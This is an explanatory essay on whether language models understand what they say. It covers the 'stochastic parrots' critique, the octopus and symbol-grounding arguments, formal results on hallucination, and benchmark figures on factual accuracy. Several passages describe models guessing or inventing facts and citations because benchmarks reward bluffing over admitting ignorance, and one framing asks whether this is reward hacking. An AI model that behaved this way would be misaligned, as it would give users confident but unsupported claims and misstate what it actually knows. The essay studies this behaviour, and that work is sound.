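# Do language models understand what they say? The charge that their outputs lack common sense, ethics and editorial accountability

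## The argument and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use to look up facts, draft documents, write software and get advice. Their output often reads as if an informed person wrote it. A loose group of critics, many of them linguists, cognitive scientists and AI ethics researchers, think this resemblance is misleading. They argue that a model has learned which words go together, which is no reason to trust its output about facts or about right and wrong.

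No single critic makes the whole case, but its parts fit together as five premises:

1. Language models learn correlations, meaning regularities in which words or ideas occur together in text.
2. Such correlations do not ground a model's claims in knowledge of the world. Grounding is whatever connects a word, or a state inside the model, to the thing it is about.
3. They do not ground the claims in norms either, so a model can repeat moral language without holding any moral standard.
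4. Nobody can inspect how a particular claim arose.
5. Nobody has editorial accountability for the claims: no identifiable party sets standards for them, checks and corrects them, and bears the consequences of error.

Each of these premises can fail without the others. A model might be like an atlas, which describes the world correctly but has no moral standards. A publisher could hire editors to check every sentence a model generates and accept liability for the mistakes, so that somebody would answer for the text even if the model understood none of it. Legibility is also independent of the rest. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, imagine a program, LOOK-UP, that predicts how far an object falls in a given time by reading the distance from a stored table. Anyone can trace each answer to its row, yet the program contains no law of gravity.

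The essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* sorts the critics' charge into seven distinct claims. It separates accountability from the rest because a system could reason flawlessly and still lack the social standing of someone who owes other people reasons. The essay also points out that when the claims are treated as one, a critic who loses on one can move to another without admitting it.

### How developers build a language model

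Software first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers then pass through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, transforms the total slightly and passes it on. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion adjustable weights. What the model has learned is stored in these weights, and there is no separate file of facts or rules for an engineer to open.

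Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, whose layers also move information between tokens. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy". As the sentence passes through the layers, the numbers that represent "it" take on information from "class".

Developers set the weights in two stages. The first is pretraining, on a body of text that can run to trillions of words. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the tokens so far:

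P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", most of the probability should fall on "be". An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually followed, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting model continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction or hold a conversation. In post-training, developers make it usable by training it further on sample prompts with good responses, then on responses that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Many also use tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

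Critics usually state the premise about correlations with pretraining in mind. Millière and Buckner reply by describing a "redescription fallacy", in which people infer that because pretraining rewards predicting tokens, a model does nothing else and therefore cannot reason. People who argue this way overlook post-training, which rewards other things. They also mistake the goal that shaped a system for a full description of the system. Evolution shaped human brains by reproductive success, but nobody thinks that this describes what a brain does when it works out a sum. The reply accepts the premise as an account of pretraining but rejects the inference from it to a list of things models can never do. This moves the dispute to experiments on finished models.

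Many chatbots can also search. Software sends out a query and adds the retrieved pages to the model's input as text, which the model uses to write its answer. The model's weights don't change. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained system from an "embedded" one, which has access to tools or the internet, and from a "distributed" one, in which the model and its tools, or the model and the person prompting it, count as a single unit. A claim about one need not hold for another. The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) doubts that search changes anything at the level of meaning. In Salvaggio's example, a chatbot checks live data to find out whether a train has left, but the state of the train still arrives as text, like any other prompt. That is true, but the chatbot's answer now changes when the train leaves, which it did not do without search. Deciding whether that kind of dependence counts as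 grounding requires a theory of meaning.

### The "stochastic parrots" paper

The best-known source of the charge is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (March 2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. Much of the paper lies outside the five premises. It covers the energy that training consumes, the money and effort that large models draw away from other research, and the way web text over-represents the views of people who already hold power.

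"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that language models have no access to meaning. A language pairs forms (sounds, letters, words) with meanings, and a model's training data contain only the forms. Bender and Alexander Koller had made the same point in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. According to the paper, people in conversation guess at each other's beliefs and intentions, and they cannot help doing the same with text from a machine, so they supply the coherence they find in it. As an example, the paper prints a biography of a Russian mercenary commander, complete with dates, ranks and battalions, that GPT-3 produced from a short prompt. The paper describes a language model as a system "for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". It calls such a system a "stochastic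 parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by probability.

Bender and colleagues tie the premise about accountability to this. Readers take fluent text for the words of someone who stands behind it, and with a language model there may be no such person. Bender and her colleagues give the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a machine translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. A footnote proposes distinguishing real communicative intent from mere steering of a model's output by asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. The premises are not independent here, because if answering for a claim is part of meaning it, a lack of accountability is also a lack of meaning. Someone who regards accountability only as a useful safeguard will treat the two as separate.

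The paper's argument from form and meaning is theoretical and, if it is sound, applies to any system that learns from text alone. Its experimental support comes from older models such as BERT, Google's system of 2018, whose performance fell when researchers removed accidental clues from test questions. Those results can't be assumed to hold for later models without new tests. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* objects that "haphazardly" describes a transformer less well than it describes older programs, which chose each word from counts of the few words before it. Salvaggio, though a sympathetic reader, objects to the paper's statement that generated text rests on no model of the reader's state of mind, since companies use human rankings to fit responses to an imagined reader.

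The four authors no longer all agree on the question. According to the essay, Margaret Mitchell, who signed the paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, has since written of models whose capabilities go far beyond parroting. Bender has not changed her view. In a November 2024 lecture, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she told students that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball. The comparison goes too far, because the toy answers at random while a model's replies depend closely on the question. Any account of these systems has to explain why so many of their replies are true.

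### Others who press the charges

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) made a different objection, that correlations yield description and prediction but no explanation. For example, "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. They thought a program lacking such counterfactuals could not tell the possible from the impossible.

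They are also the clearest advocates of the premise about norms. Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to terraform Mars. The chatbot listed arguments on both sides, disclaimed any view and, when he pressed it, replied that the humans who design, train and use such systems are responsible for aligning them with moral principles. The three authors saw in this "the moral indifference born of unintelligence" and a shifting of blame. One conversation with an early chatbot is weak evidence, especially since they report that its programmers had restricted what it could contribute on controversial subjects. Restrictions imposed by a company reveal little about what the underlying model could do. The chatbot's last answer is also close to the view of critics concerned with accountability. 澎湃新闻's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an interview with Timnit Gebru, is headlined with her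 demand that companies not use "the model got out of control" as an excuse to escape responsibility.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues for a more testable version of the premise about world knowledge. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, he grants that models have rich internal representations but thinks they are the wrong kind, because reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols, variables and rules. Better performance on unfamiliar problems would count against his view, but not against several of the other claims. Critics of AI-written encyclopedias object that no identifiable editor takes responsibility for an entry. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, set aside the question of capability. They ask what kind of activity is going on when a model works, and who bears the burden of it.

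### Two kinds of opacity

The premise that nobody can inspect how a claim arose covers two different situations. In the first, anyone can download an openly released model but cannot see from its billions of weights why it gave 1912 as a date and not 1913. In the second, outsiders do not know the sources and rules behind a model because the company often does not publish them, although it knows, or could find out, which documents it used for training, what it filtered out, what it asked human raters to reward and which instructions it gives the finished chatbot.

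Researchers have three main tools for studying a model's weights, and subject-verb agreement ("the keys to the cabinet *are*") is a convenient example.

- A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a given fact, such as whether the subject is plural, from a model's internal activity. Success shows that the information is present, though not that the model uses it.
- In an intervention, researchers change the internal activity and see whether the output changes as they predicted. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which erasing information about number damaged a model's ability to make verbs agree.
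- A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out a computation. Researchers have identified circuits for verb agreement and for some other grammatical relations.

None of this helps with unknown sources. Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for datasets that nobody documented at the start and that have grown too large to document afterwards. In one of their examples, OpenAI filtered the web text for GPT-3 by its similarity to pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nobody measured what else the filter removed. In another, the makers of a large collection threw out every page containing any of some 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, and so also removed some ordinary writing by gay and transgender people. A reader could not guess either decision from the model's output, and no probe would reveal who made it. Disclosure would, but it would not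 make the weights any easier to interpret.

### The Bender–Bubeck debate and the meanings of "understanding"

On 25 March 2025 Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on whether language models understand or only mimic their training data. Bubeck had led a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that a chatbot's output makes sense only because its readers make sense of it. She said that the claim that a chatbot understands is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that the data needed to check it must not be hidden. Bubeck replied that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder", that progress had been remarkable, and that one can judge a model's understanding only by talking to it and seeing how deep it can go. He ended by calling the models both parrot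 and spark, and said the balance was shifting.

Bender and Bubeck were closer on evidence than the billing suggests. Neither thought that scores on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, prove understanding. Bubeck proposed conversation instead, which Bender trusts least because, on her theory, a fluent partner will seem to understand whether or not it does. Her demand for open data is persuasive here, because outsiders who can't see the training set struggle to tell whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it.

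Part of the disagreement is over what "understand" means. Chen and colleagues distinguish two core accounts. On an ability-based account, understanding something means performing well with it across a suitable range of cases. On a model-based account, understanding depends on what is inside the system, such as a world model, which is an internal structure that mirrors the states and rules of some domain. They compare two programs, LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the second of which computes the distance fallen as d = ½gt². In their invented test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right, while EQUATION gets 76% because its formula ignores air resistance. LOOK-UP therefore understands falling better on the ability-based account, although EQUATION does on the model-based one.

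Some people also require that a system have acquired its ability through the right causal contact with the thing understood. Others require conscious experience.

Behavioural tests are relevant to the ability-based account if the questions are new and controlled. Millière and Buckner stress that a model can succeed by recalling a leaked test or exploiting a superficial clue, and can fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Probes, interventions and circuits are relevant to the model-based account. Training records would show what contact a model has had with a subject, but whether contact through text is enough is a philosophical question. Neither behavioural tests nor studies of a model's internals can currently settle whether it has conscious experience, and philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires it.

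## How correlations in text lead to true and false claims

The same process produces a chatbot's true answers and its false ones. It begins with the loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises. For each token of the training text,

loss = −log₂ P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

If the model gave "be" a probability of 0.9 after "To be or not to", the loss is about 0.15 bits. If it gave only 0.01, the loss is about 6.6 bits. Token probabilities multiply to give the probability of a whole text, so the losses add up, and the average over all texts is

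L(p̂) = E[−log₂ p̂(x)], for texts x from the distribution p

Here p is the distribution that the training texts come from, p̂ is the model's distribution, and E is the average. The loss is lowest when the two distributions match.

This formula has no term for truth, so it gives a high probability to a falsehood that people often write and a very low one to a fact that nobody has written down. But most of what people write about the location of Paris is correct, and they write that Paris is in France because it is. A model that predicts such text well will usually put Paris in the right country, and not by chance, as Bender's Magic 8 ball would. How far this extends to other claims depends on the kinds of regularity a model can learn.

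### What word counts capture and what they miss

The simplest regularity is that two words turn up together more often than chance would predict. Pointwise mutual information measures it:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 short windows of text, "Paris" occurs in 20, "France" in 50, and both in 8. If the words were independent, we would expect them to occur together in 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 window. They occur together eight times as often, so their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. "Texas" also occurs in 50 windows, but only 2 of them contain "Paris". That is twice the number expected by chance, or 1 bit.

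Both scores reflect something real, since Texas has a town called Paris. But neither score shows that one Paris is the capital of France and the other is a small town in Texas. Swapping x and y leaves the score unchanged, so it can't distinguish "Paris is the capital of France" from "France is the capital of Paris". A window containing "Paris is not in Texas" raises the score just as one containing "Paris is in Texas" would. If a language model were a table of such scores, the critics would be right that it makes no claims about the world.

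Word order helps a little. A trigram model, the dominant design of the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but both prompts end with "out of", so if they are equally common, any trigram model gets at least half of the endings wrong. A longer window would solve this case, but the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the window's length.

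A transformer can carry information from "She" to the end of the sentence without storing a count for every phrase in between. Some of what it learns looks more like a rule than a count. Chomsky argued in 1957 that a statistical model might judge the grammatical but nonsensical sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to be as remote from English as the same words in reverse. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which subject and verb are next to each other. The models still made the verb agree with its subject when many words separated the two, which they could not have learned from counts of neighbouring words.

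### From the training objective to what a model can do

The objection that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason or know anything, commits the redescription fallacy. Even if prediction were all a model did, the conclusion would not follow, because "predicts the next token" describes a task, not how a system performs it. For example, a model that reliably gives correct answers to problems like "17 × 23 =" that were not in its training data must be computing something close to multiplication. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who thinks next-token prediction is sufficient for solving previously unseen reasoning problems. Grzankowski accepts that developers build models by next-token prediction but finds that this fact alone gives no clear way to answer even straightforward questions about their output.

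This defeats one argument from first principles but proves nothing about any particular model. Some other such arguments are sound. Complexity theory, for example, sets provable limits on what a transformer can compute under given constraints. Millière and Buckner take seriously a more careful sceptical claim, which experiments can test: models do write sentences found nowhere in their training data, but they only interpolate, doing well on problems close to familiar ones and badly elsewhere.

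### Why a well-trained model still makes false statements

Researchers call a model's fluent, confident statement a "hallucination" when it is false or unsupported. Kalai and his colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, prove that pretraining leads to such errors even when the training text contains none. They do this by comparing the task of producing statements with the task of sorting them into valid and invalid ones.

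Divide all plausible strings of text into a valid set V and an error set E, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. Now set a quiz. Half the items come from the training distribution and are valid, and half are random picks from E. Any language model can take the quiz if we count its answer as "valid" whenever it gives a string a probability above 1/|E|. Let err be the share of errors in the model's own output and err_quiz its share of mistakes on the quiz. Then

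err ≥ 2 · err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

δ measures calibration, meaning how closely probabilities match frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance. δ is the gap between the share of training text above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

The model can make a mistake on the quiz by accepting an error string. Each error string has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the quiz, but the model gives a probability above 1/|E| to any that it accepts. An accepted error string therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's output errors as to its quiz mistakes.

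The model can also go wrong by rejecting valid strings. Suppose these make up 10% of the training text, which is 5% of the quiz. If δ is zero, 10% of the model's output also lies below the threshold. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of the output there, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. When errors vastly outnumber valid strings, that share is close to zero, so nearly all of the 10% consists of errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

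Pretraining keeps δ small. If a model put too much or too little probability above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, so training would tend to make that change. A model that answers every prompt with "I don't know" escapes the bound, but it is badly calibrated and would have a very high loss. The proof does not depend on transformers or on producing text one token at a time. Human speakers also produce one word at a time, as Kalai and colleagues remark, so "autocomplete" is a poor explanation of hallucination.

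The theorem also helps assess a common form of the critics' charge, that a system unable to tell correct statements from incorrect ones can be right only by accident. A scientific consultant argues this in CAT Lab's *Statistical Inference and (In)correctness* (2026). Kalai and colleagues prove something close to this conditional claim, but the consultant wrongly assumes that the inability covers every subject. Large models seldom misspell a word or get Einstein's birthday wrong, though they do badly on obscure birthdays. The consultant has a better point about missing information. A model asked to design a building may overlook a flood plain that nobody mentioned. Kalai and colleagues' framework excludes such errors, which depend on context outside the prompt.

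### Facts that appear once

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help you predict the next person's. Kalai and Vempala had already studied such facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), using an estimate from Alan Turing. If you draw items at random, the chance that the next one is new is roughly the number of items you have seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws so far.

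Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. If new birthday questions resemble the training text, about 20% of them will be about people whose birthday never appeared in it. A calibrated model gives a date for these people as often as the training text does, but it picks one of 365 dates at random and is wrong 364 times out of 365. Its error rate on birthdays is therefore about 20%.

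The model may still remember every birthday that appeared once in its training data, since those birthdays are used only to estimate how many others are missing. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every birthday in the data, guesses the rest and errs at about this rate, so a higher error rate isn't statistically inevitable.

The guaranteed minimum error rate is well below the headline figure unless there is a lot of data. The full bound subtracts 2/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong dates per person (364), and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a once-seen rate of 20% and perfect calibration, a million examples guarantee an error rate of at least about 8%, and a hundred million at least about 18%. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 version is similarly limited because its error term grows with the size of the training text,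 so a large enough corpus makes the bound uninformative unless one adds an assumption about how regular the facts' probabilities are. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that when Miao and Kearns varied how much of the training set was novel in simulations, hallucination changed as the theory predicts.

False claims also have causes other than missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Models also repeat mistakes in their training text, such as popular misconceptions, though post-training removes some of these. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*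 (2026) offers a rival theory, which derives hallucination from making the best use of limited storage. This would allow errors even about facts in the training text.

### Why guessing survives post-training

The theorem applies to a base model, which has been through pretraining alone. Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it does not know the answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else.

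"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that developers favour models that bluff because they compete on benchmarks that reward guessing. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of being right would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of ten popular benchmarks checked in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

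They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure can then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it scores better by abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports using a similar scheme in training rather than testing. A moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers significantly without severely damaging performance, particularly in larger models.

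The incentive explanation is plausible, but the effect of incentives is hard to isolate. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them by experiment. Some relevant evidence comes from *HalluHard*, in which Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about obscure but real artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to make things up about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a slight trace of an item in the training data encourages a model to guess. The result at least shows that models respond to unfamiliarity, and interpretability researchers have traced circuits that help determine whether a model answers.

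Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that better incentives would be enough. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Abstaining from the wrong answers requires discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, published discrimination scores for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with a score of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Even with a score of 0.85, the loss was about 28%.

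Yona and colleagues propose that a model should express its doubt instead of either answering flatly or staying silent, and that only confident errors should count as hallucinations. This seems sensible for a human reader, who can check a hedged answer, but they admit that it does nothing about confident errors. Many of the scores they collected are from old models such as GPT-4, so their estimate of the downside may be too high for current models.

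### How often current models get facts wrong

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a benchmark of factual recall. When it launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best models have since improved a great deal. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it must get about 12% wrong and give partial answers or decline on the other 9%.

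When Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time instead of declining to answer. That fits the view of Yona and colleagues that progress has come mostly from storing more facts, and less from detecting which ones are missing. For two Gemini 4 models, this rate of wrong answers is only 4%. The next lowest rate is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model that gets few answers right can therefore still have a low rate if it often declines, so the rate has to be read together with accuracy.

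Progress is also uneven across tasks. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models mention software packages that do not exist. These errors are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name. In about 40,000 outputs from each of five models, the share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in a 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%. The five included small and mid-range models, so the comparison does not show that the strongest models have failed to improve.

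### What web search fixes

Search supplies facts that a model's weights lack, and it nearly solves this problem for short factual questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, a benchmark whose answer key is wrong about 3% of the time. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 scored 55.8% on questions it had to answer from memory and 77.7% on questions it could use search to answer. The two sets of questions differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much search helps.

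HalluHard is much harder, with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups. The model is instructed to cite sources. Outside programming, a second model extracts individual claims, retrieves the cited texts and checks the claims against them. On average, search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2% and that of GPT-5.2-thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%. On legal questions, however, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6% with search.

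The research questions show what search repairs and what it leaves:

| Model | Web search | Reference does not exist or is wrong | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | off | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | on | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, most references are real, but for GPT-5.2-thinking about half the claims still go beyond what the source supports. Part of the reason is that many research papers are PDFs, which the models could not open from the retrieved links. A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so these rates do not measure how many claims are false. The automatic judge also agreed with human annotators on only 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. Both models date from late 2025 and have stronger successors.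 The fault is still serious for readers, because a real link makes an unsupported claim look checked. Audits of chatbots' answers about the news have also found sourcing errors.

Search doesn't fix every cause of error. It doesn't help a model count letters, and when a search finds nothing, guessing can still raise the model's score on a benchmark that gives no credit for declining to answer. A model also has to identify when it needs to search, which still requires it to distinguish questions it can answer reliably from those it can't.

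Models can make false claims even when the input contains the right information. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models in small artificial worlds, including grids and chess positions, where the correct answer is always known. The strongest models made almost no mistakes about what they could observe directly, but they made errors about earlier observations and about what would happen next. Models also consistently favored statements from the environment over their own observations. If they do the same when searching the web, a false page could displace a correct answer.

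## Whether text alone can give words meaning

A statement can be false only if it is about something. When a chatbot gives the wrong birthday for a physicist, we call it an error because we take the name in its answer to refer to that physicist. Some critics think the reader supplies that reference, and that the model has only produced a string of characters that looks like a claim.

Philosophers raised this problem long before language models could write. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese characters. People pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, which describe only the shapes of the characters, and passes out answers that convince native speakers. The man still understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running the same rules wouldn't either.

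In 1990 Stevan Harnad posed the "symbol grounding problem" with a similar case. Suppose you know no language at all and try to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters, and you never reach the things they stand for.

Bender and Koller (2020) applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. In their story, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models now give plausible answers to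 such questions. In their version of the story, nobody ever detects the octopus, but its messages still seem to mean nothing to it.

The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. The octopus receives only forms, which are signals and the order in which they arrive.
2. The meaning of a form is its relation to something outside language, such as coconuts or what a speaker intends to convey.
3. Nobody can learn this relation from forms alone.
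4. If a system has not learned what its words mean, they have no meaning except what readers supply.

If all four are true, neither the octopus's messages nor the output of a model trained only on text means anything in itself. Bender and Koller argue mainly for the first three, which support their claim that such a system has "a priori no way to learn meaning". The fourth is needed to conclude that a system that can't learn meaning also produces output that has none in itself.

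The argument depends mostly on the premise that nobody can learn meaning from forms alone. The story stipulates that the octopus receives only forms, and Bender and Koller define meaning as a link to something outside language. But how much forms reveal is a substantive question about information, and in the story they answer it only by appealing to intuition. Coconuts have influenced many of the messages the octopus has read, even though it has never seen one.

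### What assertions in a text reveal

Bender and Koller also discussed a machine that has to learn what program code does by reading it, without ever seeing a program run. They acknowledged that tests in the code might make this possible. Programmers write tests such as `x = 3; assert x == 3` to state that two expressions have the same value, and they usually write tests that pass. English has rough equivalents, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", which means that two descriptions fit one animal. People are more likely to write such a sentence when it is true.

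Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could recover from assertions under ideal conditions. They replaced the text with an oracle that truthfully answers any question of the form "do these two expressions have the same value here?" Write e and e′ for the expressions, κ for the surrounding text, and ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of e in that text. The oracle's answer is

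ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

The learner may ask the oracle a finite number of questions to build a representation of each expression. A second program, with no access to the oracle, then compares two representations. For every context in which both expressions are valid, it must decide correctly whether they have the same value.

This is always possible if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. In a language of simple sums, for example, "2+6" is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, checks whether each has the same value as the target, and records the position of the first match. The search has to end, because at worst it reaches the target itself. The first match for both "2+2" and "3+1" is "4", so they get the same position, while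 expressions with different values get different positions.

The method can fail when an expression's value depends on context. Consider this program:

```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Here n stands for a number written out in the program, and M is a fixed number, possibly infinite, that the learner doesn't know. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` well enough to determine, for every n, whether they have the same value. Suppose the oracle has answered "same" every time, and the largest n the learner asked about was 1,000. If M is infinite, the two expressions have the same value for every n, but if M is 1,001, they differ at n = 1,001. The learner has received the same answers in both cases, so it builds the same representations and must be wrong in one of them. Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because M could still be larger than any n the learner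 has tried.

The standard is severe because the learner must give perfect answers about an unlimited range of numbers. If n never exceeds a billion, the learner can find M in about 30 questions by repeatedly halving the range. Sight and touch wouldn't help with the unlimited version unless they revealed M. The theorem seems to me to show a limit of finite evidence more than a special weakness of text.

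The artificial languages also differ from human ones. English is not strongly transparent, because "she" and "the cat" refer to different things in different places, so the positive result doesn't cover it. The negative example does have an English version ("There is a number. Seven is less than it."), but in the formal languages an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, whereas the truth of "it is raining" depends on the weather. The oracle never lies, as people sometimes do. The definition also doesn't allow a learner to make mistakes, though people make them in languages they understand. Merrill and colleagues expect human language to be harder than code, if anything, but say they "do not prove anything about natural languages".

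Even where the learner succeeds, it learns less than meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. It learns that "2+2" and "4" have the same value, but not that this value is the number of legs a cat has. Merrill and colleagues accept that a system with no grounding cannot have meaning if meaning consists in identifying real objects. People who think that models' words have meaning must therefore either define meaning differently or find another connection between the words and the world.

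### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, define meaning differently and object that Bender and Koller assume that meaning depends on reference instead of showing it. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist. People also once used the names "the morning star" and "the evening star" without knowing that both refer to Venus.

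Even ordinary objects are a problem for a theory based on reference. A country could issue postage stamps made of glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages. You have never seen such things, but you can tell they would be stamps because you know that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mostly in its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery.

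Text is good evidence of these relations because people used their concepts to write it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produces. They accept that models lack parts of some concepts. Their octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, just as people who had never heard of H₂O lacked part of the concept of water, but neither gap makes the word meaningless.

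The best objection comes from Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid its people call "water" is not H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, both peoples connect "water" with the same other words and draw the same inferences from it, yet they are talking about different liquids. So conceptual role alone does not fix what a word refers to, and without reference it is hard to explain what makes a sentence true or false.

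Piantadosi and Hill can answer that reference is part of the role of some words, a point they accept. But a model trained only on text is then missing that part for "coconut", the kind of word the octopus story is about. Millière and Buckner add that Ned Block, one of the theory's main developers, had in mind roles that connect sensory input to behaviour. They also question whether learned correlations amount to inferential relations or only simulate them. Piantadosi and Hill's reply works best for words like "justice", which nobody learns by pointing at an example.

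### Reference inherited from a language community

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) draw a more hopeful lesson from Twin Earth. If what people know about water doesn't determine what "water" refers to, a speaker may need to know very little to refer.

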